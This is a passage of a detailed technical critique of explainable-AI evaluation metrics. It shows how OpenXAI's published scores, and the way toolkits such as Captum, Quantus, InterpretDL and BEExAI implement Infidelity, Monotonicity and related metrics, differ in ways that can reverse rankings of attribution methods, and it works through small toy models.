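| Models | One logistic regression and one network per dataset | Decision trees, other networks, repeated training |

OpenXAI can't add small amounts of noise to categorical features, so it switches their values at random with a probability of about 8%. This makes the average change the same size as for the continuous features.

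The number of top features, K, used for the scores is unclear because the paper's description doesn't match its results. Agarwal and colleagues write that they average over all possible values of K. For the random control, the expected feature agreement is K divided by the number of features, so averaging over every K would give about 0.5. The conference paper reports 0.496 for this control on Adult Income, but the revised paper reports 0.188. Adult Income has 13 features, so averaging over K = 1 to 4 would give 0.192, close to the revised score. The other datasets show the same pattern.

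The experiments also used different settings from the software's documented defaults. By default, the noise function uses a standard deviation of 0.05 and switches 3% of categories, but the experiments used 0.1 and 8% to compute the published PGI and PGU scores. A user who keeps the defaults won't reproduce those scores.

The stability metrics add so little noise to the input that they can penalize methods for using random samples. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad all sample, so their attributions may differ slightly between two almost identical inputs. Dividing that difference by a tiny change in the input produces a very large score. On the synthetic data with logistic regression, LIME has a RIS of 9.10, SHAP 9.35 and SmoothGrad 9.69, closer to the random control's 11.58 than to Integrated Gradients' 1.17. More samples would probably improve their scores but require more computation.

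### Two versions, two sets of winners

Agarwal and colleagues counted 22 metrics in the conference version of their paper: eight for faithfulness, three for stability and eleven for fairness, one for each of the faithfulness and stability metrics. They give the total as eleven in the revised abstract, although 22 still appears elsewhere in the paper. The fairness comparisons are still included, so the lower total reflects a different way of counting.

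In both versions of the paper, the researchers argue that OpenXAI covers the popular faithfulness and stability metrics in Quantus. That is hard to accept for faithfulness, because only two of OpenXAI's faithfulness metrics, PGI and PGU, work without a ground truth, while Quantus had nine faithfulness metrics in its 2023 count. OpenXAI's stronger claim to novelty was its combination of fairness comparisons, fixed models and public rankings.

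The results changed much more than the count. These are the scores on Adult Income with logistic regression, where higher is better for both metrics:

| Method | Sign agreement, conference | Sign agreement, revised | PGI, conference | PGI, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.250 | 0.093 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.138 | 0.999 | 0.039 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 1.000 | 0.039 | 0.124 |
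| Gradient × input | 0.070 | 0.359 | 0.073 | 0.062 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.741 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.124 |
| SHAP | 0.133 | 0.362 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| LIME | 0.858 | 0.924 | 0.094 | 0.126 |

In the conference results, Vanilla Gradients scores worse than random numbers on both metrics. That should have been a warning, since its order and signs ought to match the coefficients exactly. Sign agreement is probably low because the code explained whichever class the model predicted. Explaining the negative class reverses every sign, so the gradient's signs would match those of the coefficients only for people the model predicted to have high incomes.

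The signs of the attributions could also explain the low PGI. If the code picked the features with the highest signed values, it would have missed those with large negative attributions. SmoothGrad would avoid this problem if it used absolute values, the default in the Captum function that OpenXAI uses for it, and SmoothGrad did rank first. But the revised paper doesn't explain the change, so this account is only inferred from the numbers. The researchers also changed the split between training and test data, trained the models for longer and reduced COMPAS from 18,876 rows to 6,172, so no single correction explains every difference.

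In the results presented at the conference, a different method led each category of metrics. SmoothGrad led on PGU, by 43% on average across datasets. LIME led on sign agreement by 62% and on signed-rank agreement by 65%. Gradient × input had the smallest disparities between groups. Agarwal and colleagues suggested that users consult the leaderboards to choose a method that suits their application.

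In the revised results, LIME no longer leads on the sign metrics, and Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do best on PGI on average. Gradient × input and SHAP now show the most notable disparities on Adult Income, whereas the 2022 results favored gradient × input on fairness.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. For the neural networks, gradient × input has the best PGI on German Credit, at 0.065 compared with 0.056 for Vanilla Gradients. On Adult Income, it scores only 0.071, compared with 0.233 for Integrated Gradients and 0.069 for random numbers. SHAP ranks second on German Credit at 0.063 but scores 0.068 on Adult Income, just below random numbers.

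Integrated Gradients is usually the most stable method in the revised results, with average log scores of 1.95 for RIS and 1.86 for ROS, compared with 3.16 and 2.91 for Vanilla Gradients and 3.37 and 4.49 for gradient × input. The most extreme reversal is SmoothGrad's RIS for the network on the synthetic data, which went from the best in 2022, at 1.11, to the worst in the revision, at 31.27, far above the random control's 11.58. The reported standard error of 1.00 suggests that a single input may be responsible, because one would expect that value if one enormous score dominated the average before the logarithm was taken.

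The rule for choosing a winner also changed, from the stability score closest to zero in the conference paper to the lowest score in the revised paper. On German Credit with logistic regression, the revised RIS is −0.01 for Vanilla Gradients, which wins under the old rule, and −0.78 for Integrated Gradients, which wins under the new one. The new rule makes more sense, because a negative logarithm means the attribution changed proportionally less than the input.

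### The leaderboards

Agarwal and colleagues described their leaderboards as the first public ones for explainable AI. OpenXAI's website has a leaderboard for each of the two models on six datasets, but none for the Pima and Framingham data. Researchers can submit their own methods through a form, but they must compute the scores themselves and include the full code.

Every OpenXAI leaderboard lists the same six built-in methods and no outside submissions. The leaderboards omit the random control, so visitors can't see that Vanilla Gradients scored below that control on Adult Income. One column of fairness scores for the Adult Income network is still marked "TBD".

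The page still shows the agreement and stability scores from 2022, which the revision replaced. It also sorts the stability scores by their distance from zero. For the HELOC network, this puts SmoothGrad fourth with a RIS of −3.11, although it would be first if lower scores were better.

Some entries also look like copying errors:

- **Gradient × input on German Credit.** With logistic regression, all eight of its faithfulness scores are identical to those on the synthetic data. Its feature agreement appears as 0.785, but the 2022 results for German Credit give 0.126.
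- **PGI and PGU on HELOC.** The two columns appear to be swapped for the logistic regression. SmoothGrad has the worst score on both, whereas in the conference paper it has the best.
- **RRS and ROS for the networks.** These columns have the opposite labels from the 2022 results.

The German Credit error lifts gradient × input from last place on feature agreement, just behind SHAP's 0.130, to fifth of six.

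## Five programs that compute Infidelity

OpenXAI's published scores disagree with each other even though one team controls its formulas, data and code. Infidelity is implemented independently by several toolkits, with no single team in control. Le and colleagues measured large gaps between the toolkits' Infidelity scores and attribute them to different default perturbation functions. The source code contains several other causes, some of which can reverse the ranking of two attributions even on a model as simple as 3x₁ + x₂.

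### The formula

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced the metric in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It tests how well an attribution predicts the change in the output when the input changes:

Infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The last column gives the values for the small model at (2, 4) when x₁ drops to zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Small model |
|---|---|---|
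| f(x) | The model's output for the input x, such as the score of one class | 10 |
| I | The perturbation, with one number per feature, to subtract from x | (2, 0) |
| f(x) − f(x − I) | The observed drop in the output | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Φ | The attribution, here the gradient | (3, 1) |
| I·Φ | The predicted drop: each number in I times the matching attribution, all added up | 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6 |
| E | The average over many perturbations | |

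The gradient exactly predicts both this drop and the drop of 4 when x₂ goes to zero, so its Infidelity over the two perturbations is 0. Gradient × input, which is (6, 4), predicts drops of 12 and 16. These are too high by 6 and 12, so its Infidelity is the average of the squared errors, 90.

The simpler size formula ranked the two attributions in the opposite order. Infidelity first multiplies the attribution by the size of the change, so the attribution should be a rate, such as "3 per unit of x₁". Gradient × input already includes the feature's value, and the formula multiplies by that value a second time.

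### Perturbations in the original paper

Yeh and colleagues ask for "significant" perturbations and keep tiny ones for a separate metric, Max-Sensitivity. They list four ways to choose I:

- the difference between the input and a fixed baseline
- the same difference for only some of the features
- the difference between the input and a baseline with random noise added
- the difference between the input and a baseline drawn at random from several

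For images, they also propose removing random squares, because the model loses little information when scattered pixels are removed but their neighbors remain.

This freedom has a price, because the perturbation determines which attribution can get the best score. Yeh and colleagues prove several such results:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Change one feature by an amount that approaches zero | The gradient |
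| Set one feature at a time to zero | One that, multiplied by the input, gives the drop each feature causes |
| Move the whole input to a fixed baseline | Any whose products with I add up to the total drop |
| Remove random sets of features, with the weights used in SHAP | One that, multiplied by the input, gives the values SHAP estimates |

As a check, they scored SHAP with the perturbation from the last row, and SHAP ranked first. A low Infidelity score can therefore mean that the method is faithful, that someone chose the perturbation it was built around, or both.

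A perturbation can also be chosen to suit one specific question. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from the explanations which half each model used. To compute Infidelity, the perturbation removed the left or right half of the image. Integrated Gradients had an Infidelity of 0.35, and people who saw it were right 53% of the time, close to chance. An attribution optimized for this perturbation had an Infidelity of 0.00 and led to 88% correct answers. The plain gradient did worst, with 0.55 and 47%. Explanations with lower Infidelity led to more correct answers, but there were only four explanations, and one of them was optimized for the metric.

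### Real-valued and binary perturbations

In the formula, I holds the amount by which each feature changes, such as (2, 0). Some programs use a binary I instead, with a 1 for each feature that changes and a 0 for each that doesn't. Setting x₁ to zero then gives I = (1, 0). The model still receives the altered input (0, 4), so the observed drop stays the same, but the predicted drop changes.

With binary I, the predicted drops are the attributions themselves, as in the size formula, so the gradient scores 9 and gradient × input scores 0. This reverses the ranking of the two attributions, although the model, the attributions and the altered inputs have not changed.

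Both versions are legitimate. An appendix by Yeh and colleagues writes the real-valued perturbation as a binary list z times the input, feature by feature. The input can then move over to the attribution without changing the result:

(z × x)·Φ = z·(x × Φ)

Scoring the gradient with real-valued I is therefore the same calculation as scoring gradient × input with binary I. On the small model, both give 0. The scores of 90 and 9 come from the mismatched pairs.

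Yeh and colleagues call attributions like the gradient "local" and attributions like gradient × input "global". (Many other researchers use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction.) They recommend comparing the two types separately, and do so in their own experiments. On handwritten digits, the gradient has an Infidelity of 4.12, measured with a noisy baseline, and gradient × input has an Infidelity of 2.38, measured by removing squares. Because the perturbations differ, the lower number isn't evidence that multiplying by the input helped.

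Toolkit users often want a single ranking of Saliency, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. That ranking mixes two types of attribution, and neither version of I is fair to both types.

### The scaling constant β

Multiplying every attribution by 10 doesn't change what a heatmap looks like, but it ruins the Infidelity score. On the small model with real-valued I, ten times the gradient is (30, 10), which predicts drops of 60 and 40 and scores 2,106. The scaling constant β corrects for this:

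β = E[(I·Φ)(f(x) − f(x − I))] ÷ E[(I·Φ)²]

The program multiplies every predicted drop by a factor β and then computes Infidelity as usual. For each input and each attribution, it uses the β that minimizes the average squared gap, like the slope of a best-fit line through the origin.

For gradient × input with real-valued I, the predicted drops are 12 and 16, and the observed drops are 6 and 4. This gives β = (12 × 6 + 16 × 4) ÷ (12² + 16²) = 136 ÷ 400 = 0.34. Multiplying the predictions by β reduces them to 4.08 and 5.44, and the score falls from 90 to 2.88.

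According to InterpretDL's documentation, β is in the original code but not in the paper. The paper does omit the formula, but the researchers write in its appendix that they "perform optimal scaling" before computing Infidelity. Their published scores therefore include a scaling step that is missing from their definition of the metric.

The table shows all four combinations on the small model, removing one feature at a time:

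| Attribution | Real-valued I | Real-valued I, with β | Binary I | Binary I, with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Gradient × input (6, 4) | 90 | 2.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times the gradient (30, 10) | 2,106 | 0 | 306 | 1.8 |
| Gradient with the signs reversed (−3, −1) | 104 | 0 | 53 | 1.8 |
| All zeros (0, 0) | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

When I is real-valued, ten times the gradient scores far worse than gradient × input without β, but adding β gives ten times the gradient a perfect score and gradient × input an imperfect one. So β can also reverse the ranking of two attributions if they differ in scale.

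The row with reversed signs is more worrying. An attribution of (−3, −1) implies that both features lower the output, when both raise it. But β comes out as −1, which flips the signs back and produces a perfect score. None of the three toolkits that can apply β restricts it to positive values. A researcher who explains the wrong class in a two-class model, and so reverses every sign, could not detect the mistake from this version of Infidelity.

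No score with β can be higher than the one in the last row, because a β of 0 turns any attribution into the all-zero one, and the best β can't do worse than that. The all-zero score is the average squared drop, so dividing by it would put every score with β between 0 and 1. Gradient × input would get 2.88 ÷ 26 = 0.11. None of the toolkits does this, so their scores keep the scale of the model's output.

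### Five implementations

The table compares the settings in the original experiments with the code or documentation of five toolkits.

| | Perturbation | I in the product I·Φ | β | Model output | Perturbations per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Noisy baseline or removed squares | Matched to the type of attribution | Yes | Raw | 1,000 |
| Captum | User's own function | User's choice | Off by default | User's choice | 10 |
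| Quantus | Black squares, 4 pixels wide | Apparently real-valued | No documented option | Raw | 10 |
| InterpretDL | Gray squares, 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide | Binary | Always | Raw | 1,235 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels |
| AttriBench | User's choice | Real-valued | Always | User's choice | User's choice |
| BEExAI | Noise in place of the whole input | Real-valued | Never | Probability, or predicted value in regression | 5 |

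In Captum, the user writes a function that returns both I and the altered input. If the function returns only the altered input, a Captum helper can compute I. By default, the helper divides each feature's change by the feature's distance from the baseline, so a removed feature gets a 1 and an unchanged one gets a 0. This suits global attributions. For local attributions, the user has to switch the division off.

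Quantus' documentation describes the predicted drop as a product of the attribution and the input perturbation. That fits a real-valued I, but the documentation doesn't give the exact calculation.

InterpretDL slides each square across the image in steps of 8 pixels. This involves no randomness, so repeated runs give the same score. The code also sums the attribution over the three color channels, which counts most pixels three times. Without β, this would inflate the predicted drops, but InterpretDL's β cancels the effect.

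InterpretDL has a separate version for text that replaces one to five neighboring tokens (words or parts of words) with padding. In long documents, it instead replaces 1% to 5% of the tokens at random. Binary I is the only sensible option for text, because subtracting one token's vocabulary number from another's is meaningless.

AttriBench subtracts I from the input and multiplies the same I by the attribution, exactly as in the formula. This puts global attributions at a disadvantage, and the user can't fix it by choosing a different perturbation. Dividing the attributions by the input beforehand would remove the disadvantage for features that aren't zero.

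### Differences that the paper allows

Many of the differences between these settings aren't mistakes. For example, the paper doesn't fix the size of the squares. Yeh and colleagues used squares 1 to 10 pixels wide for handwritten digits and 10 to 30 pixels wide for ImageNet photos in their experiments. For photos, Quantus' default is below that range and all three of InterpretDL's sizes are above it. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, a Quantus square covers 0.03% of the area and InterpretDL's largest covers about a third. Covering more of the image usually changes the output more, and Infidelity squares the error in predicting that change, so the scores can easily differ by orders of magnitude.

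InterpretDL and Quantus are more alike on digits than they appear from their default settings. InterpretDL enlarges an image until its shorter side has 224 pixels, so each pixel of a 28 × 28 digit becomes an 8 × 8 block. Its smallest square then hides 4 × 4 of the original pixels, the same as in Quantus. If the user keeps the digit at 28 pixels because the model needs that size, none of the squares fits, and the code has no altered images to score.

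The number of perturbations is also open, but Captum's default of 10 is very few. If the perturbations are Gaussian noise on both features of the small model, the score of gradient × input has a typical relative random error of √(2/n), where n is the number of perturbations. That is 45% with 10 perturbations and 4.5% with the 1,000 used in the original experiments. The error matters less when all attribution methods are scored on the same perturbations. AttriBench guarantees this for the methods in one run, and InterpretDL does so with its fixed grid. Captum runs the user's function again on every call, so two methods get different noise unless the user fixes the random seed.

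Either the raw output or the probability is also acceptable, and the more suitable one is whichever the gradients were taken of. But the choice greatly changes the scale of the score. In the earlier two-class example, removing a region lowers the raw output by 6 but the probability by only 0.018, so an all-zero attribution would score 36 on the raw output and 0.0003 on the probability.

For this reason, no Infidelity score is good or bad in itself. But CrucibleXAI, another explanation library, publishes fixed grades that label a score below 0.02 "excellent" and one above 0.20 "very poor". Gradient × input scored 90 on the small model, which would be "very poor". If the model's output were in dollars and someone converted it to hundreds of dollars, the attributions and the drops would all shrink by a factor of 100. The score would shrink by a factor of 10,000 to 0.009, and the same explanation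 would be graded "excellent".

### Differences that change the question

Infidelity measures whether an attribution gets both the size and the proportions of the drops in the model's output right, but with β it measures only the proportions. The proportions are enough for someone who only wants to know which features matter most. Telling a loan applicant how much of the score is due to income requires the version without β, which InterpretDL and AttriBench don't offer.

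The size of the perturbation makes an even larger difference. The example in Captum's documentation subtracts random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 from the input, so the input barely changes. BEExAI uses noise with the same standard deviation, but its code sets I to the input minus the noise and then subtracts I from the input:

x − (x − noise) = noise

The model receives almost all zeros. On the small model, with real-valued I and without β, gradient × input has an expected score of 0.00016 with Captum's example and 324 with BEExAI's code. The second score is about two million times the first, although the attribution and the amount of noise are the same.

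BEExAI's documentation describes the procedure as adding significant noise to the input, so the subtraction may be a slip. Even so, the result is one of the perturbations Yeh and colleagues list, the difference from a noisy baseline, with zero as the baseline. Captum's example is further from the paper, since such small noise is hardly significant. The name "noisy baseline" may have caused the confusion. The erdem.pl tutorial *Measuring XAI methods with Infidelity and Sensitivity* (2021) also explains it as a random vector used directly as I, whereas in the paper I is the input minus a noisy baseline.

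The gradient scores 0 with Captum's example and almost exactly 0 with BEExAI's code, because the small model is linear. A model whose output levels off, such as f(x) = min(x, 1), which is flat above x = 1, shows the difference better. At x = 2, the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients without its final multiplication gives 0.5, the average slope between 0 and 2.

| Perturbation | Observed drop | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the average slope |
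|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x by 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Set x to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of the small change, and the average slope does so for the large one. A benchmark that uses Captum's example noise will tend to favor gradients, and whoever runs it may conclude that gradients are more faithful in general.

BEExAI's version is also limited because it moves all features to almost the same place in all five perturbations, so it mostly tests whether the products of input and attribution add up to the total drop. On the small model, that total is 10. The attribution (0, 2.5) gives x₁ no credit, but it still scores about 0.0001 because 2 × 0 + 4 × 2.5 is also 10. BEExAI's Infidelity is therefore closer to Completeness than to a test of individual features. Adding β would make this worse, because a single factor could scale nearly any attribution to match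 the one repeated total.

The published results are consistent with a test that separates methods poorly. In *BEExAI*, the Infidelity scores of six methods for a neural network that predicts diamond prices all lie between 0.098 and 0.107. Saliency scores best, but it comes last on three other faithfulness metrics in the same table (Faithfulness Correlation, Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency). It is the only one of the six methods that is local by default, so a real-valued I may have helped it.

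### Errors

Some differences can't be defended this way. For regression models, BEExAI's code takes the absolute value of the observed drop but not of the predicted drop. For example, the model 3x₁ − x₂ outputs −1 at (1, 4). Moving both features to zero raises the output to 0, a drop of −1. The gradient (3, −1) gives a predicted drop of 3 − 4 = −1, which is exactly right. But the code changes the observed drop to +1 and gives the gradient a score of about 4.

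*BEExAI* argues that removing an important feature can push a predicted price up or down, so only the size of the change should count. That makes sense for metrics that only measure how much the output moves, but Infidelity compares two signed numbers, and removing the sign from one breaks the comparison. The paper names four metrics that use absolute drops for regression, and Infidelity isn't one of them, so readers have to look at the code to learn that it uses them too.

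The paper also uses absolute attributions for regression. In the same example, (3, 1) gives a predicted drop of 7 and a score of about 36. Taking absolute values on both sides doesn't fix the comparison, because the effects of x₁ and x₂ partly cancel in the model but add up in the predicted drop.

Absolute values also cause problems in classification. The Infidelity examples in Captum's and Quantus' documentation both use Saliency, which discards the sign of the gradient. When the features of 3x₁ − x₂ are removed one at a time at (2, 4), with real-valued I, the signed gradient scores 0 and Saliency scores 32. Scaling by β only reduces this to 22, because a single factor can't correct the sign for x₂ without making x₁ less accurate. The metric correctly penalizes Saliency for the missing sign, but Saliency was never meant to include it, and a user who copies the example will blame the explanation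 for the high score.

InterpretDL's code can give wrong scores when a user evaluates more than one image. It saves the observed drops after the first call so that it can quickly score other attributions for the same image, but it doesn't check whether the next image is the same. Unless the user creates a new evaluator or sets the "recompute" option, the code compares the second image's attribution with the first image's drops, and the resulting score shows no sign of the error.

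Captum's helper can also produce the mismatched pair from the small model. A user who scores the gradient but forgets to switch off the division pairs binary I with a local attribution and gets a score of 9 instead of 0. Captum's documentation explains the setting and lists Saliency, Guided Backprop and GradCAM among the methods that need the division off.

Captum's "normalize" option applies β, but Quantus's "normalise" option by default divides each attribution by its largest value. The similar names make it easy for a user moving from Captum to Quantus to switch on "normalise" expecting the same setting. On the small model, doing so changes the gradient to (1, 0.33) and gradient × input to (1, 0.67), while the observed drops remain 6 and 4. With real-valued I, the gradient then scores 11.56 and gradient × input scores 8.89. Captum's option gives 0 and 2.88, which reverses their ranking.

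## Other metrics whose names or definitions do not match

Infidelity has one published formula, but its scores differ because programmers fill in the details differently. Other metrics are named inconsistently. At least four different calculations are called "Monotonicity", and Pixel-Flipping, Region Perturbation and Selectivity are nearly the same calculation.

### Four versions of Monotonicity

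Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, presented AIX360 and described its Monotonicity metric. The program starts with every feature at its baseline value. It then restores the features that have positive attributions, from the least to the most important, and records the class probability p after each step. The attribution passes if the probability never falls:

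p₀ ≤ p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ …

According to AIX360's documentation, the function returns True or False. trustML, a package that builds on AIX360, averages these results over many inputs, so its score is the share that are True.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, gave the same name to a rank correlation:

Monotonicity = Spearman correlation between |aᵢ| and eᵢ

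Here aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and eᵢ is the model's expected error when the value of feature i is unknown and the other features stay fixed. The score is 1 if the two lists put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

We can compare the two on small models at (2, 4) by assuming that an unknown feature is equally likely to be 0 or 4 and squaring the error. For 3x₁ + x₂, not knowing x₁ moves the output up or down by 6, so the expected squared error is 36. Not knowing x₂ either lowers the output by 4 or leaves it unchanged, so the expected squared error is 8. The table uses the model's output in place of the probability, which makes no difference if the probability rises and falls with the output.

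| Model | Attribution | Outputs as features return | Arya | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ | (3, 1) | 0, 4, 10 | True | 1 |
| 3x₁ + x₂ | (1, 9) | 0, 6, 10 | True | −1 |
| x₁ − 3x₂ | (1, 3), from Saliency | 0, 2, −10 | False | 1 |

The attribution (1, 9) ranks x₁ and x₂ in the wrong order, but it passes Arya's test because both features raise the output, so any order would pass. In the last row, Saliency drops the minus sign of x₂. Nguyen's version ignores signs and still gives a perfect score, while Arya's version fails the attribution because restoring x₂, which Saliency marks as positive, lowers the output.

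*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) used both monotonicity metrics and described Nguyen's as following the same idea as Arya's. That is true only loosely, in that both relate importance to the model's output. Quantus offers both, and its README lists each as "Monotonicity Metric", distinguished only by citation. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* uses the clearer names Monotonicity-Arya and Monotonicity-Nguyen.

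BEExAI has a third version, based on a formula from the toolkit XAI-Bench. It restores features from most to least important and checks whether each one improves the output by at least as much as the next. The score is the share of these comparisons that pass. On 3x₁ + x₂, an attribution that ranks x₁ first should score 1, because the improvements are 6 and then 4.

The code gives it a score of 0. At each step the code stores the gap between the full output and the current output, but for the starting point it stores the baseline output instead. The list should be 10, 4, 0 but is 0, 4, 0, so the gap appears to grow before it shrinks. The error affects only the first comparison, which determines the whole score for a model with two features but is one of nine comparisons for a model with ten.

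*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives a fourth version. It compares two inputs, the second at least as large as the first in every feature. Replacing the same features in both must lower the output for the second input at least as much as for the first. The printed formula contains only model outputs, so an attribution could affect the result only if it is used to choose which features to replace.

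### A citation doesn't guarantee the formula

Naming the original paper would show which Monotonicity a score refers to, but a toolkit's description of a metric can differ from the paper it cites. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also proposed Effective Complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that someone must know for the model's expected error to fall below a tolerance. Quantus cites their paper for its Effective Complexity metric but describes the metric as the number of attributions whose absolute value exceeds a threshold.

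The paper's formula and Quantus' description can give different results for the model 3x₁ + x₂, with a tolerance of 10 for the expected error and a threshold of 2 for the attributions. For the attribution (3, 1), the formula gives 1, because knowing x₁ leaves an error of 8, which is within the tolerance. For (1, 9), the formula gives 2, because the top-ranked feature is x₂ and knowing it leaves an error of 36. The count in Quantus' description is 1 in both cases, because it doesn't use the model.

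### Several names for one procedure

Bach and colleagues introduced Pixel-Flipping in 2015. The program removes the features with the highest attributions first and records how the output falls. Region Perturbation and Selectivity do the same with patches of an image. IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) uses segments, which are irregular groups of similar neighboring pixels. These are the settings documented for Pixel-Flipping, Region Perturbation, Selectivity and IROF in Quantus:

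| | Pixel-Flipping | Region Perturbation | Selectivity | IROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed at each step | One feature | 8 × 8 patch | 8 × 8 patch | One segment |
| Replacement | Black | Black | Black | Mean |
| Order | Highest first | Highest first, lowest first or random | Highest first | Highest first |
| Limit on steps | None | 100 patches | None | None |
| Default result | A curve per input | A curve per input | A curve per input | One average |

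Pixel-Flipping also works on tables and time series. On a 224 × 224 image, it takes about 50,000 steps if each pixel counts as one feature, while Selectivity takes 784. Removing 64 pixels per step makes Pixel-Flipping faster, but it still differs from Region Perturbation because the 64 pixels can be anywhere in the image. Removing scattered pixels usually hides less information from a model than removing one solid square.

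With default settings, the only documented difference between Region Perturbation and Selectivity is the limit of 100 patches. The limit has no effect on an image of a handwritten digit, where only nine patches fit, but it can reverse a ranking on a large image. Suppose an image has 784 patches. Under attribution A, the output averages 0.7 over the first 100 patches and 0.05 over the other 684. Under attribution B, it averages 0.5 and then 0.3. Lower is better, so B ranks higher after 100 patches, but A ranks higher over all 784, with an average of 0.13 compared with 0.33 for B.

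Whether a higher or lower score is better can also change. The README describes IROF as the area over the curve, so higher is better, whereas lower is better for the area under the curve. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) mix up the two directions in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, which proposes a form for documenting metrics. They fill one out for Deletion, which is scored by the area under the curve, and warn that a method could get a "high" score by making the model's confidence collapse for the wrong reasons. But a collapse makes the area small, so the score would be low. Their form has no field for which direction is better.

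### Maximum or average sensitivity

Le and colleagues observed that toolkits often rename metrics, but their example wrongly matched Sensitivity in Captum with Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus. The only function in the "Sensitivity" section of Captum's documentation is sensitivity_max, which returns the maximum, so its counterpart in Quantus is Max-Sensitivity.

Using the average or the maximum can change which attribution looks more stable. If five altered inputs change one attribution by 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 16%, the average is 4% and the maximum is 16%. An attribution that changes by 6% every time looks worse on the average but much better on the maximum. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* recommends looking at the maximum as well as the average, because one large deviation may matter in high-stakes settings. But the maximum depends more on the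 number of samples, since an extra sample can raise it but never lower it.

Even the correct pair gives different numbers. Captum changes each input value by at most 0.02 by default, while the example in Quantus' README uses a bound of 0.2. For gradient × input on 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 4), the largest possible change in the explanation is 0.9% with the smaller bound and 8.8% with the larger one.

The README's example also rescales each set of attributions by its maximum before comparing them. If a small change to the input makes every attribution 10% larger, Captum's score is 10%, but the rescaled attributions are identical, so the example's score is 0.

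### Faithfulness Estimate in three toolkits

The toolkits sometimes agree on a metric's basic procedure. For example, Faithfulness Estimate replaces one feature at a time and correlates the attributions with the resulting drops in the model's output. Le and colleagues found this metric in Quantus, AIX360 and XAI-Bench. The table compares the description by Arya and colleagues with the defaults in Quantus.

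| | AIX360 | Quantus |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pearson | Spearman |
| Correlated with the attributions | Remaining probability, with the sign of the result reversed | Drop in the output |
| Model output | Probability | Raw |
| Replacement value | Chosen by the user | Black |

The difference in the second row does not matter, because a low remaining probability means a large drop. XAI-Bench differs more from both. Its datasets are synthetic and their distribution is known, so it can average over plausible values of the missing feature instead of inserting a fixed one.

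Pearson correlation depends on the sizes of the numbers, while Spearman correlation depends only on their order. Suppose that removing three features lowers the output by 1, 2 and 10:

| Attribution | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 0.91 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 10) | 0.98 | 0.5 |

Pearson correlation is higher for the attribution that captures how dominant the third feature is, and Spearman correlation is higher for the one with the right order. The paper reporting the 2023 experiment that used both Monotonicity metrics describes Faithfulness Estimate as a Pearson correlation and cites Quantus for its categories, so a reader who repeats the experiment with today's defaults would compute something other than a Pearson correlation.

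AIX360's documentation is also ambiguous. It describes "incrementally removing" features, which a programmer could easily take to mean that removed features stay removed, but Arya and colleagues write that the program restores each feature before replacing the next. For the function 3x₁ + x₂ with gradient × input attributions of (6, 4), restoring each feature gives outputs of 4 and 6 and a perfect score of 1. If removed features stay removed, the outputs are 4 and 0 and the score is −1.

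### Signs, outputs, averages and ties

Keeping or dropping the signs of attributions can have an equally large effect on the same formula. For the function x₁ − 3x₂ at (2, 4), removing x₁ lowers the output by 2 and removing x₂ raises it by 12. The signed gradient (1, −3) gets a Faithfulness Estimate of 1, while its absolute values (1, 3) get −1. Quantus keeps signs by default, but the example on the metric's documentation page switches to absolute values.

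The choice between raw outputs and probabilities can also reverse a score, even with Spearman correlation. Suppose a model has two classes with raw outputs of 2 and 0. Removing feature 1 lowers both outputs by 3, and removing feature 2 lowers only the first by 1. The attribution (3, 1) for the first class matches the drops in its raw output, so it scores 1. The probability of that class depends only on the difference between the outputs, so it stays at 0.88 without feature 1 and falls to 0.73 without feature 2. Using probabilities, the same attribution scores −1. Quantus describes Faithfulness Estimate as using probability drops, but the metric uses raw outputs by default. Pixel-Flipping, in the same toolkit, uses probabilities.

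OpenXAI and Quantus compute relative output stability differently. The metric divides the relative change in an attribution by the relative change in the model's output. OpenXAI uses probabilities as the output, and Quantus uses raw outputs, also called logits. Suppose a small change to the input moves the logits from (10, 0) to (9, 0) and changes the attribution by 10%. The logits also change by 10%, so OpenXAI's formula would give a score of 1 if it used them. With probabilities, the score is about 900, because the higher probability stays close to 1 and the lower one close to 0. A method can therefore look very unstable in OpenXAI only because the model assigns its answer a probability close to 1.

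Metrics also differ in whether and when they average over inputs. In Quantus, Faithfulness Estimate returns one score per input by default, while Faithfulness Correlation returns a single average, from which a reader can't recover the individual scores. BEExAI's Monotonicity averages the model's outputs over all inputs before comparing them, so inputs can cancel each other out. Suppose the two most important features improve the output by 10 and 0 for one input and by 4 and 6 for another. Only the first input passes on its own, but the averages, 7 and 3, also pass, so the score is 1 instead of one half.

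Ties matter most when a model's outputs or an attribution's values are all the same. If a model returns the same probability for every input, every attribution passes Arya's test and gets a perfect score from BEExAI, because both accept ties. A correlation is undefined in this case because its formula divides zero by zero. Python's standard functions then return "not a number", and so does an ordinary average that includes one such result. Users can drop these inputs, which changes the set the average covers, or count them as 0, which treats an undefined score as a mediocre one.

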